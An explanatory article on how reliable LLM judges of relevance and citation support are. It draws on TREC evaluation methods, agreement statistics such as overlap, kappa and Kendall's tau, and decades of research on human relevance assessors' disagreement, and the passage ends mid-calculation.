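# How reliable are automated judges of grounding and relevance in model outputs?

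## What do these judges decide, and how is their reliability measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model that labels documents or answers in place of a person. Developers of search engines, chatbots and research assistants use such judges because their systems produce far more text than people can grade. The judges covered here label relevance, which is how well a document meets the information need behind a query, and grounding, which is whether a given source text supports an answer's statements. People who label for an evaluation are called assessors. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have worked with assessors since the 1960s, and most methods for checking an LLM judge come from earlier work on checking assessors.

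### One query, two verdicts

Both labels are used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a document collection for passages relevant to a user's question, and a language model then writes an answer from those passages, with citations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such systems at its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a recurring exercise in which research groups run their systems on shared data. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) uses a running example in which a user asks how sport affects society (athletes' pay, inclusion, culture, business) and how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports.

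The collection behind this query holds about 113.5 million passages from web pages, most of them 500 to 1,000 characters long. In the organisers' pipeline, two search models each fetch 1,000 passages, one by matching weighted words and the other by comparing numerical representations of meaning. The pipeline merges the two lists, a language model reorders the result, and the top 100 passages go to the model that writes the answer. The answer can be up to 400 words long, and its sentences cite by identifier the passages meant to support them.

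A relevance judge decides whether a passage is relevant to a query. The track splits the query into smaller parts, such as "athlete compensation issues", and grades a passage from 0 to 4 by how many parts it covers. A passage that covers one part gets a 2, two or three parts a 3, and four or more a 4. For example, a passage on college scholarships, racial integration in the professional leagues and the business of sport gets a 4, while one that deals only with how sport reflects society's values gets a 2.

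Does this passage support this sentence? Support is grounding at the smallest scale, one sentence against one cited passage. It is full if the passage backs all of the information in the sentence, partial if it backs some, and otherwise none. The college passage fully supports a general sentence about sport's many effects on society. It partly supports a sentence that joins Jackie Robinson's breaking of the racial barrier in baseball to a claim about inequality today. It gives no support to a sentence about Covid-19 disrupting training and sponsorship. So a passage with the top relevance grade can still be useless as a citation. (Nor is support the same as truth, since a passage can fully support a sentence and be wrong.)

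Whether a passage supports a sentence can be a close call. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an answer about how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. One sentence in the answer says that Swift became less naive and chose partners with more discernment as she matured. The cited passage includes an unnamed source's remark that heartbreak had left her "way less naive". A human assessor marked this as no support, while GPT-4o, the LLM judge, marked it as partial support.

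The track scores a whole answer by counting each verdict of full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. Suppose an answer has three sentences, the first with a partly supporting citation, the second with a fully supporting one and the third with no citation. Weighted precision divides the total by the number of citations, giving 1.5/2 = 0.75. Weighted recall divides it by the number of sentences, giving 1.5/3 = 0.5, so it penalises the uncited sentence. Systems in the 2024 track could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but judges checked only the first, to save money. Assessors in another TREC track checked up to two cited documents per sentence, but *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) reports that no one tried to determine whether two partly supporting documents would together fully support the sentence.

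### How a test collection works

Relevance judgments have a longer history than support judgments and are usually part of a test collection. Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*, lists its three parts: a set of documents, a set of information needs (here, queries), and judgments of which documents a system should retrieve for each query. A research group runs its system on every query and submits the ranked lists, which together are called a run.

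Assessors can't judge every document for every query. A standard TREC collection of the period had at least 800,000 documents and 50 queries, which makes at least 40 million possible judgments. Sampling documents at random doesn't help, because so few are relevant to any one query that a sample of manageable size would contain almost none. TREC uses pooling instead. For each query, the organisers merge the top documents from each run, usually the top 100, remove duplicates and give the resulting pool to an assessor. Every document outside the pool counts as not relevant.

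That last assumption is sometimes false, but it does little harm if the pooled runs are varied enough that few relevant documents are missing from all of them. It also makes the collection reusable, since a group can later score a new system without hiring assessors. However, a new system may find relevant documents that no earlier system found and get no credit for them. This is why Voorhees, in *Building Reusable Test Collections*, describes the aim as an unbiased set of relevant documents rather than the largest possible one.

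The organisers use the judgments to score each run on every query, then average its scores over the queries. A common choice of score is nDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain). It divides the relevance grade of each of the top k documents by log₂(position + 1), so that a good document counts for less the lower it is ranked, and adds up the results. It then divides this sum by the sum for the best possible ordering, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

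### A language model in the assessor's place

Pooling makes judging feasible, but judging is still expensive. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) reports that for one TREC track with 50 queries, assessors spent more than 700 hours judging more than 86,000 pooled documents, at a cost of about $15,000. That is roughly half a minute per document. The paper also describes how a language model could help, by summarising documents for a human assessor, proposing labels that a person accepts or rejects, or doing all of the judging itself. People usually use "LLM judge" to mean the last of these.

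*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) adapts the instructions that TREC gave its human assessors into a prompt for a model. The prompt starts with the grading scale. A web page scores 1 if someone writing a report on the topic would use anything in it, and 2 if it is mainly about the topic or holds vital information on it. The query and the text of the page follow. Some versions add a fuller description of what the searcher wanted, which can matter a good deal. For the query "hubble telescope achievements", for example, TREC's notes exclude pages that discuss only the telescope's shortcomings and repairs. The next instruction is to consider the searcher's intent before choosing a score. Some versions also require separate scores for topicality and trustworthiness, without defining either. The last part specifies the output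 format so that a program can read the label.

*UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) implements this approach as an open-source tool. It uses the four grades that NIST assessors had used on the same data: 0 for a passage unrelated to the query, 1 for one that is related but doesn't answer it, 2 for one with an unclear or partly buried answer, and 3 for one dedicated to the query with the exact answer. The tool gives the model one query and one passage at a time, and the model returns one grade. The support judge of Thakur and colleagues works similarly, with a sentence and its cited passage as input. Its prompt suggests checking whether it would be accurate to put "according to the citation" in front of the sentence.

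Checking an automated judge means checking the whole instrument, including the model. *Dear Algo* (2026) lists the instrument's parts: the model and its version, the prompt, the grading rules, the scale, the settings for generating text and any threshold applied to the output. If any of these changes, the earlier check may no longer hold.

### Three senses of "reliable"

Calling an LLM judge reliable can mean that it gives the same label as a person to the same item, that its labels rank a group of systems in the same order as people's labels would, or that an absolute rate computed from its labels, such as "8% of sentences unsupported", is close to the true rate. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes research on relevance judges as measuring agreement on labels and rankings. The absolute rate needs a separate check, because a judge can pass one of these tests and fail another.

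Researchers evaluating search systems have traditionally focused mainly on how the systems rank against each other. Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, calls a test collection reliable if it predicts the relative worth of different approaches, and warns that the absolute score means little because it changes when the assessor changes. A claim that 8% of a model's sentences are unsupported is an absolute score, which test collections were not designed to provide.

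### Agreement on single items

Suppose two judges label the same 100 documents as relevant (yes) or not (no). Either judge can be a person or a model.

| | Second judge: yes | Second judge: no |
|---|---|---|
| First judge: yes | 20 | 10 |
| First judge: no | 10 | 60 |

They give the same label to 20 + 60 = 80 documents, so raw agreement is 80%. Overlap leaves out the documents that both reject:

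overlap = (both yes) / (at least one yes) = 20 / (20 + 10 + 10) = 0.5

The two judges agree on four in five documents overall, but on only half of the documents that at least one of them judged relevant.

Cohen's kappa takes a different route and subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. If A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

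Each judge labels 30% of the documents yes and 70% no. Two judges labeling at random at those rates would both say yes 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and both say no 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so E = 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. As a rule of thumb, the textbook page *Assessing relevance* treats values above 0.8 as good, values from 0.67 to 0.8 as fair, and lower values as a dubious basis for an evaluation, but it notes that the cutoffs depend on the purpose.

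The correction for chance matters most when one label is rare. If 8 of 100 sentences are unsupported, a judge that marks every sentence as supported has 92% raw agreement with a perfect assessor but a kappa of 0.

Kappa, however, depends on the mix of items. Adding 900 plainly irrelevant documents that both judges reject to the example above raises raw agreement to 98% and kappa to about 0.66, although the judges agree no more than before on the original documents. Overlap stays at 0.5. The choice of cutoff also affects the figures, because overlap needs yes-or-no labels. On UMBRELA's scale, grades 0 and 1 are usually merged into "not relevant" and grades 2 and 3 into "relevant".

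Neither measure treats one of the judges as correct, so calling a judgment an error requires choosing a standard. Thomas and colleagues argue for the person who had the information need, because that person knows best what the query meant. In practice the standard is often whichever assessors were available, so readers have reason to ask who the humans were behind any agreement figure.

### The order of systems

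Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same systems by going through them pair by pair. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, define it as follows. Let N be the number of systems, C the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders. Then

tau = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2)

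If human labels rank four systems A, B, C, D and an LLM judge's labels rank them A, B, D, C, five of the six pairs are in the same order and one, C and D, is swapped. Kendall's tau is then (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

The share of swapped pairs is easier to picture than tau, and one follows from the other. Without ties, every pair is either in the same order or swapped, so if s is the swapped share, the share in the same order is 1 − s. Tau is the difference between the two shares, (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s, which gives

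s = (1 − tau) / 2

For the four systems this is (1 − 0.67) / 2, or one pair in six. Researchers often treat two rankings with a tau of 0.9 or more as equivalent, though at 0.9, 5% of pairs are still swapped. With 40 runs there are 780 pairs, so 39 would be in the wrong order.

It matters which 39 pairs are swapped, but tau gives a swap at the bottom of the table the same weight as one at the top. Yilmaz and colleagues illustrate this with an example of eight systems. One method scrambles the best four systems and ranks the rest correctly, while another ranks the best four correctly and scrambles the rest. Both have a tau of 0.64, but only the second is useful for choosing a winner.

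Including weak systems can also inflate tau. If two very weak systems are added to the four above, and both rankings put them last in the same order, there are 15 pairs with one swap, and tau rises from 0.67 to 0.87. The judge is still no better at telling C from D. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* points out that this is a problem for practitioners, who mostly want to compare a few strong systems or small variations of a single one.

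### The absolute rate

Two more quantities describe how a judge's errors distort a rate, here the rate of unsupported sentences.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases (unsupported sentences) that the judge flags.

Specificity is the share of non-cases (supported sentences) that the judge leaves unflagged.

Take 1,000 sentences of which 80, or 8%, are unsupported, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 72 of the 80 bad sentences. It also flags 5% of the 920 good ones, which is 46. The reported rate is therefore 118 in 1,000, or 11.8%, nearly half as much again as the truth. In general, if p is the true rate,

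reported rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

When few sentences are faulty, even a small error rate on good sentences can produce many false alarms relative to correct flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an extreme example of judge error, in which a judge that marks every response as correct gives a measured accuracy of 100%, whatever the true accuracy is. Correction formulas can estimate the true rate from the judge's results if someone has measured how often the judge is wrong on good cases and on faulty ones.

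The judge in this example does reasonably well on single items, labeling 94.6% of the sentences correctly, with a kappa of about 0.70. It can also rank systems correctly, given enough sentences, if its sensitivity and specificity are the same for every system. The reported rate then rises whenever the true rate does, so the systems stay in the right order even though all their scores are wrong.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) works through a case where that condition fails because the judge's error rates differ between two versions of a system. The judge marks whole answers as pass or fail. Its sensitivity, the share of good answers it passes, is again 0.90, and its specificity, the share of bad answers it fails, is 0.95. The new version truly succeeds on 65% of tasks and the old version on 63%. With equal error rates, the new version would score 1.7 percentage points higher.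 But if the judge is slightly harsher on the new version's good answers, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar, and its sensitivity there is 0.87, the new version scores a quarter of a point lower. The judge then ranks the wrong version first, even though it is still right on about 90% of answers for both. Running more tasks won't help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong difference.

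A judge can also report the correct rate of unsupported sentences while labeling individual sentences wrongly. Suppose 8 of 100 sentences are unsupported and a judge flags 8 others. The reported rate of 8% is correct, but kappa is about −0.09, slightly worse than chance. An editor who used the flags to decide what to fix would rewrite eight supported sentences and leave the eight unsupported ones in place.

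## How much do people disagree about relevance, and why?

The first recorded test of search systems was abandoned because its assessors couldn't agree on which documents were relevant. Gull published the account in 1956, and Saracevic (2008) retells it in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*. Two organisations each indexed the same 15,000 documents in their own way, searched them for the same 98 requests, and judged the results. One group counted 2,200 relevant documents and the other 1,998, but the two lists had little in common. Even after each group reviewed the other's list and accepted some more documents, they agreed on 30.9%.

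According to Saracevic, later researchers concluded that they should use only one judge per query. This avoids arguments over relevance but hides how much people disagree, so the evidence on that comes from the few studies in which a second person judged the same documents.

### The overlap figures

Lesk and Salton (1968) had eight students or librarians write 48 queries and judge how relevant 1,268 library and information science abstracts were to them. Each then judged the abstracts against six queries that somebody else had written. The overlap between the relevance judgments of the query's author and the second judge was 0.30.

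Burgin (1992) used 1,239 documents on cystic fibrosis, 100 queries and four sets of relevance judgments. The judgments came from the researchers who wrote the queries, nine other researchers, four postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer. Saracevic puts the agreement between the sets at 40%, while Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, put it at 0.49. Neither source explains how the figure was calculated. Agreement can be calculated across all four sets together or averaged over pairs, so both figures may be right.

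Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, used the queries of TREC-4, the conference's fourth round. The assessor who wrote each query had already judged its pool, and two other TREC assessors now judged part of the pool again. NIST used 14 assessors in all. The overlap with the query's author was 0.42 for one of the new sets and 0.49 for the other. For one query, a new assessor found nothing relevant at all, and Voorhees left it out. A comparison of the official TREC-6 judgments with those of a team at the University of Waterloo gave 0.33. (The ranking of search systems barely changed in either case.)

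Parry and colleagues repeated the exercise on a modern collection, the passages and web queries of TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track. Eight academics who work on retrieval graded passages from 0 to 3, with two assigned to each of the 43 queries. The overlap was 0.15.

In the table, a narrative is a paragraph that spells out what counts as relevant.

| Study | What assessors knew of the need | Documents | Scale | Overlap |
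|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesk and Salton | Written query | Abstracts, library science | Yes/no | 0.30 |
| Burgin | Written query | Cystic fibrosis papers | Yes/no | 0.40 or 0.49 |
| Voorhees, TREC-4 | Short description | Mainly news articles | Yes/no | 0.42 and 0.49 |
| Voorhees, TREC-6 | Title, description, narrative | Mainly news articles | Yes/no | 0.33 |
| Parry and colleagues | Web query only | Short web passages | 0 to 3 | 0.15 |

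Overlap is a strict measure of agreement. If two assessors accept the same number of documents and their overlap is v, the chance that one accepts a document the other accepted is 2v / (1 + v). That chance is about 62% for an overlap of 0.45 and about 46% for an overlap of 0.30.

### Why the figures aren't comparable

The table shows agreement falling by about two-thirds between 2000 and 2025, mostly because of the grading scale. With four grades, two people who give a passage a 2 and a 3 count as disagreeing, although both think it relevant. When Parry and colleagues merged the grades into yes and no, the overlap rose to between 0.45 and 0.48, about the same as in TREC-4.

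Even the 0.15 may be unreliable. In Parry and colleagues' four-grade results, overlap equals Cohen's kappa in each of the four query groups (0.12, 0.17, 0.11 and 0.19), which looks like a copying error. They also define overlap as common judgments divided by all judgments. Read literally, that definition counts documents that both assessors reject, which the older measure leaves out.

Sampling also reduced the number of disagreements found in TREC-4. For each query, the new assessors saw at most 200 documents that the query's author had accepted and 200 that the author had rejected. That was 91% of the accepted documents on average, but less than 14% of the rejected ones. The comparison therefore leaves out most of the documents that the author rejected but somebody else would have accepted.

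The averages in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) show how large this effect is. Out of every 1,000 documents in the TREC-4 pools, the topic's author judged about 82 relevant, and one of the new assessors would have judged about 90 relevant. About 42 documents were in both sets, leaving 40 that only the author accepted and 48 that only the new assessor would have accepted.

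overlap in the whole pool = 42 / (42 + 40 + 48) ≈ 0.32

The sample includes about 38 of the 42 documents that both the author and the new assessor accepted, 37 of the 40 that only the author accepted, and 7 of the 48 that only the new assessor accepted.

overlap in the sample = 38 / (38 + 37 + 7) ≈ 0.46

The paper calculates the overlap for each query and then averages, which gives slightly different numbers. The 0.42 and 0.49 in the sample become an estimated 0.30 and 0.35 in the whole pool. Parry and colleagues took all the passages graded 1 or higher but only some of the rest, so their yes-or-no figure is probably too high as well.

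Overlap also depends on the number of assessors. Saracevic reports 30% overlap for the TREC-4 experiment because all three assessors had to accept a document for it to count as agreement. Adding a third assessor can shrink the set of documents that everyone accepts and enlarge the set that at least one person accepts, so the overlap falls or stays the same.

Parry and colleagues list 0.36 for Voorhees without giving a derivation, and elsewhere in the same paper they describe the values as around 0.4. The 0.36 differs from both the pairwise figures for the sample (0.42 and 0.49) and the figure for all three assessors (0.30), but it could be an average of several of these. The better figures for agreement between two TREC-4 assessors are 0.42 to 0.49 for the documents they both judged and an estimated 0.30 to 0.35 for the full pool.

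The table doesn't show whether the length of the query statement or the type of document explains the remaining differences in overlap. TREC-4 assessors had no narratives, as Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, but TREC-6 assessors did. Yet the TREC-6 overlap is lower than the TREC-4 overlap before the correction for sampling, and about equal to it afterward. The Waterloo team also had a different background from TREC's assessors, and judged whatever its own searches turned up instead of a random sample. On yes-or-no labels, two people usually have an overlap of 0.3 to 0.5, over material as different as medical papers and web passages. It would be unwise to read much into where a study falls in that range.

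### What people judge by

These figures are low partly because "relevant" covers more than being on the topic. In one of Cuadra and Katter's (1967) experiments, 230 psychology students rated nine journal abstracts against eight short statements of what somebody needed to know. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* lists the five kinds of influence that Cuadra and Katter identified: the document, the statement of the topic, the conditions of judging, the scale, and the person. An experiment like this can show what affects a rating, but it's less suited to finding out what people look for when they need information, because the students were rating documents for a need that wasn't their own.

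Schamber, Eisenberg and Nilan (1990) argued that researchers should start from the person who needs information. In their view, relevance depends on how that person sees the link between a piece of information and their need at a given moment, so it can change as they learn more. The paper re-examines earlier work and does not itself elicit relevance criteria.

In open-ended interviews, Barry (1994) asked students and academics what made them want to pursue or drop documents that a search on their own problem had returned. Besides topic, they cared whether the information was new to them, whether they could understand it, whether the source was good, whether they agreed with it, and how much time they had.

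Several of these criteria can't be judged from the text alone. A clear introduction to a disease helps a patient on the day of diagnosis but not a month later. Cooper had made a similar point in the early 1970s, when he proposed separating topical relevance from utility and named credibility and recency as part of what makes a document useful.

TREC deliberately excludes most of these sources of disagreement. *Relatively Relevant* (Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin, 2010) explains that its assessors need only find something they could use in a report, and that they judge each document independently, so a tenth article with the same facts is as relevant as the first. This should make labels more consistent but move them further from what a searcher would want. Assessors can still disagree because their background knowledge differs and the rule doesn't specify how much information is enough.

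### The person judging

Saracevic distinguishes four sources of relevance judgments: the person who asked the question, a specialist in the subject, an information professional such as a librarian, and a bystander such as a student hired for the job. Test collections rarely include judgments from the person who asked, because such people are hard to recruit.

Bailey and colleagues (2008) compared three classes of judge: task experts who had written the queries, task experts who had not written them, and non-experts who had not written them. Agreement between the classes was low. Wakeling and colleagues cite this study and two others as evidence that assessors who know more about a topic judge it better.

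Experts also seem to agree with one another more than non-experts do. Rees and Schultz (1967) had 153 people judge 16 documents for a real research project on diabetes. Agreement was 56 to 58% among medical experts, 50% among medical students and 40 to 44% among medical librarians. But training made little difference in Cuadra and Katter's experiment, where the correlations between judges were 0.41, 0.41, 0.49 and 0.44 from the least to the most experienced group. Saracevic concludes that experts judge more consistently and more strictly, but warns that the studies used different measures and that such conclusions are hypotheses.

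More reassuringly, Wakeling and colleagues found high agreement between people judging web pages for their own search tasks and outsiders judging the same pages. Twenty volunteers at a university each supplied two search tasks they had recently done or were about to do, and judged 15 pages per task. For eight of these volunteers, five other participants also judged the pages. These outsiders knew less about the topics, found them less interesting and took longer. They may have agreed with the volunteers because they saw, verbatim, the volunteers' written descriptions of the search's purpose and what a relevant page would contain. The web pages also came from ten pages of search results, so some were probably easy to reject.

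A shared working environment may matter as much as expertise. In the study by Parry and colleagues, the yes-or-no labels of the two academics who judged each query had an overlap of 0.71 to 0.89, compared with 0.45 to 0.48 when one set of labels came from the original NIST judgments. The academics worked in the same field and had the same instructions. The overlap figures probably exaggerate the gap, because it is smaller by Cohen's kappa, at 0.34 to 0.47 against 0.28 to 0.31.

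### The need behind the query

The Deep Learning track published its queries without narratives, so the academics had to guess what each searcher wanted. Parry and colleagues asked them to write down their guesses. One query was "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder). One academic imagined the sibling of someone with cerebral palsy, who wanted to know how the condition would affect them. The other imagined a medical reader who already knew the terms and needed only the connection between specific types of dysarthria and cerebral palsy. The second academic rejected nearly everything. Agreement among the two academics and the original assessor on this query was close to chance.

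Two people can also agree on what the searcher wants and still grade passages differently. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both academics wanted the distance or travel time between the airport and Paris, and gave the top grade only to passages that stated it succinctly. At the lower grades, one gave partial credit to passages that only placed the airport near Paris, while the other rejected most passages without travel details. In nine cases, a passage went from the lowest grade to the highest. In some of these, the passage answered "do goldfish grow" but called the fish only "it" or "they", and the assessors disagreed about whether a passage has to make sense by itself.

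The evidence is mixed on whether a written narrative prevents much of this disagreement. Parry and colleagues chose three queries on which agreement had been low, middling and high, and had annotators judge each under one of two fixed narratives. Agreement rose by 79% from the hardest query to the middle one, and by only another 1% to the easiest. They conclude that the ambiguity of the query's wording matters most, whichever narrative people use. But three queries is a very small sample, and comparing hard queries with easy ones doesn't show how much a narrative helps on a given query.

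According to Wakeling and colleagues' summary, Al-Harbi and Smucker found some evidence that short descriptions lead outsiders to accept more documents as relevant, because outsiders can then interpret the criteria more liberally. In a 2012 experiment with legal documents, however, more detailed instructions did not reduce assessors' errors. A narrative can remove doubt about who is asking and why, but people still have to interpret it.

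### Where to draw the line

Two assessors with the same searcher in mind must still decide how much relevant material a document needs to contain, and TREC's rule requires little. Sormunen (2002) had nine master's students grade 5,271 documents from TREC-7 and TREC-8 on a four-point scale. They rated 25% of TREC's relevant documents as not relevant and another 36% as only marginally relevant, but accepted just 1% of the documents that TREC had rejected. Disagreement this one-sided looks more like a difference in threshold than random noise around a common standard.

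A scale with more grades has more thresholds for assessors to disagree about. In a pilot for Parry and colleagues' study, the original assessors had given 1.5% of passages the top grade and 30.8% the second-highest, while the new annotators gave 11.8% the top grade and 10.8% the second-highest. The annotators reported that they were unsure what separated a relevant passage from a highly relevant one. One person's threshold can also shift while they judge a series of documents, which researchers discovered because of how collections happen to be built.

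### Assessors who contradict themselves

TREC's document collections contain many near-copies, such as newswire stories that an agency sent out twice and web pages found on several sites. Assessors usually judged both copies without knowing they were near-copies. *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson, 2011) used these pairs to test assessors' self-consistency.

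They looked for pairs of judged documents with a text similarity of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and checked by hand that nearly all such pairs were duplicates. They then kept the pairs in which the assessor had accepted at least one copy. Depending on the collection, the assessor had rejected the other copy in 15 to 19% of these pairs. On a three-grade scale the figure reached 24%, and most of the contradictions were between "not relevant" and "partially relevant". In about a quarter of the web queries with enough duplicates to check, the contradiction rate was well above what chance variation would produce.

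These numbers can be converted directly into overlap, because a pair is consistent here if the assessor accepted both copies, and the total includes only pairs in which the assessor accepted at least one. These assessors' overlap with themselves was therefore 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 between two people.

Random slips or a shifting standard could explain the contradictions. Sanderson and colleagues distinguished between them using the order in which assessors saw the documents, which TREC's files preserve. If the standard shifts, contradictory labels should be more common when the two copies of a document are further apart, whereas the distance shouldn't matter if assessors slip at random.

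Distance did matter. In one web collection, called wt10g, copies with contradictory labels were 455 documents apart on average, and copies with the same label 207. In another, gov2, the distances were 248 and 165. But when an assessor in wt10g had called one copy highly relevant and the other not relevant, the average distance was 221, almost the same as for consistent pairs. These stark contradictions look like ordinary slips, while the standard for borderline documents seems to drift. (Forgetting would produce the same pattern as drift. Scholer and colleagues found that assessors were more consistent when they had seen similar documents in between, which may have reminded them of their earlier criteria.)

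The order of documents also affects judgments, an effect Scholer and colleagues call inertia. In gov2, assessors accepted 20% of documents overall but 42% of those that came right after one they had accepted. The same pattern appears in the contradictory pairs, where the content is nearly identical and only the preceding document differs. This suggests that the effect isn't simply due to relevant documents sitting next to each other in the collection.

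Assessors seem to judge more consistently when they run their own searches and judge the ranked results, which tends to bring similar documents up together. Assessors who worked this way on the TREC-6 queries contradicted themselves on 8% of duplicate pairs, half the rate of the official TREC-6 assessors.

### Inattention

Some labels are wrong because the assessor wasn't reading carefully. Al-Harbi and Smucker had people think aloud while judging TREC documents. They traced disagreements with the original assessors to problems with the topic, with the document, and with the assessor, such as a lack of knowledge or concentration. Some people were so unsure that their labels were guesses.

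The strongest evidence for carelessness comes from TREC's Legal track, where participants could appeal against a label and a "topic authority", who stood in for the lawyer in charge of the case, made the final decision. Grossman and Cormack (2011) re-analysed the appeals and concluded that the great majority of errors were plain failures to follow the written guidelines. But *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* points out that participants appealed only when they thought the mistake was beyond argument. The appeals were therefore bound to contain many blatant mistakes, and they are weak evidence of how common such mistakes are among all disagreements.

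### Error or legitimate difference?

A label is an error if the assessor would retract it on reflection, for example after noticing a paragraph they had skipped. A difference is legitimate if both assessors would keep their labels on reflection, because they have different needs or different thresholds for relevance. This distinction matters to anyone who treats human labels as the standard, because more careful assessment would reduce errors but would not remove legitimate differences.

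*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* said in 2012 that nobody knew how much of the disagreement was due to inattention, to different conceptions of relevance or to different thresholds. The duplicate pairs allow a rough guess. If two assessors shared a need and a threshold and differed only through slips, they should overlap with each other about as much as each does with themselves, which is above 0.8. The overlap between assessors is actually 0.5 or less, so slips probably explain a minority of the disagreement.

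This argument has two problems. First, assessors saw both copies while working on the same query, when their criteria were fairly fresh. Resnick and Savage (1964) waited a month before asking 46 technical professionals to judge the same reports and patent disclosures again, and found that they agreed with their own earlier judgments of full documents only 54% of the time. Their needs may have changed in that month, so some of the disagreement may not be error. Second, an assessor who misunderstands the query will probably misjudge both copies in the same way and so appear consistent.

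A more direct test is to show people where they disagree and let them reconsider. Gull's two groups did this and still disagreed in most cases, but they had competing systems and little incentive to concede. A better test would hide who gave the other label and ask people to explain why they kept or changed their own. Even then, some people would change their labels to be agreeable, so a change wouldn't prove that the original label was wrong.

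Another way to separate errors from legitimate disagreement is to have assessors write down what they are looking for before they start. A third person can then check each label against the assessor's statement. A label that contradicts it is very likely an error. If two assessors give opposite labels and each label follows from that assessor's own statement, the disagreement is legitimate. It should then mostly disappear when both judge again under the same statement, and any that remains would have to come from thresholds, wording or slips.

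The Legal track's solution of giving one person the final say works when that person is entitled to decide what counts as relevant, as a lawyer is in a lawsuit (though Scholer and colleagues note that this person's idea of relevance probably changes over time too). The Deep Learning track's queries came from a search engine's logs, and nobody can ask the searchers what they meant. If one assessor assumes that the dysarthria query came from a worried sibling and another assumes it came from a clinician, they may judge the passages differently without either making a mistake that an authority could correct.

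## Does disagreement between people change which system comes out best?

Two assessors often judge quite different documents relevant to the same query, so a search system's score depends on who did the judging. In *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, Harter (1996) complained that researchers knew about these differences but had hardly studied how they affect evaluations. Lesk and Salton (1968) and Burgin (1992) were exceptions. Each study re-scored systems with other people's labels and, according to Parry and colleagues, found that the systems' ranking did not change. But both studies used fewer than 1,300 documents. Harter called for thorough tests of when differences between assessors matter, and Voorhees carried out the best-known one on TREC's much larger collections.

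### Re-scoring every run with other people's labels

Voorhees had three sets of labels for each of 48 TREC-4 queries, one from the query's author and two from other assessors. Picking one of the three for each query produces a complete set of judgments, and there are 3⁴⁸, or about 8 × 10²², ways to do this. NIST might have ended up with any of these complete sets if it had assigned the queries to assessors differently.

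There are too many mixed sets to try them all, so Voorhees drew a random sample and scored the runs on each one by mean average precision. To calculate average precision for one query, each relevant document gets a score, which is the share of relevant documents in the system's list from the top down to that document, or zero if the system missed it. Average precision is the average of these scores. If three documents are relevant and the system returns two of them, at positions 1 and 4, its average precision is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. If another assessor judges the missed document not relevant, the system's average precision rises by half, to (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, even though its list is the same.

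Each mixed set produces a ranking of the runs. NIST's *Consistency* reports a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938 between these rankings, so two rankings typically put about 3% of pairs of runs in opposite orders. For the 33 runs that searched the full collection, that is about 16 of the 528 pairs. Voorhees got similar results with other queries, other measures and other groups of assessors. It also made little difference to combine the assessors' opinions, for example by counting a document as relevant if any of them had accepted it, or only if all of them had.

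For each pair of systems, Voorhees estimated a swap probability, the share of mixed sets in which the system that usually loses comes out ahead. If A beats B on 9,700 of 10,000 mixed sets, the swap probability is 3%. The maximum is 50%, where either system is equally likely to win, depending on the choice of assessors.

The 0.938 is probably somewhat too high. Two randomly drawn mixed sets use the same assessor for about a third of the queries, which guarantees some agreement. The new assessors also saw only a small sample of the documents that the query's author had rejected, and the rest stayed "not relevant" in every set. A full re-judging by new people would have changed more labels and might have swapped the order of more pairs of systems.

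### Why the scores move and the order mostly doesn't

The order of two systems depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose a strict assessor lowers system A's score from 0.30 to 0.22 and system B's from 0.25 to 0.17. Both scores fall by more than a quarter, but A still leads by 0.05.

*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* reports a more drastic test, in which the original TREC-4 labels were flipped at random, as often as a second assessor had disagreed with them. This changed roughly half of the "relevant" labels and 5% of the "not relevant" ones. More than half of the documents now labeled relevant were random picks from those originally labeled not relevant. Few systems had ranked these documents highly, so mean average precision dropped to half or less of its value under the second assessor's real labels. The ranking of systems still had a tau of 0.91 to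 0.92 with the ranking from those real labels, because every system's score fell by a similar amount.

Some changes do affect the difference between two systems' scores. A new assessor might read one query in a way that suits system A's documents and another in a way that suits system B's. These effects can be large on a single query, but they tend to cancel out when scores are averaged over many queries.

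Suppose A is truly better than B by 0.05, averaged over all queries. On any one query, the choice of assessor adds noise to the difference between them. The noise is as likely to help A as B, and has a standard deviation of 0.2, four times A's true lead. If the noise on one query is independent of the noise on the next, its average over n queries has a standard deviation of

0.2 / √n

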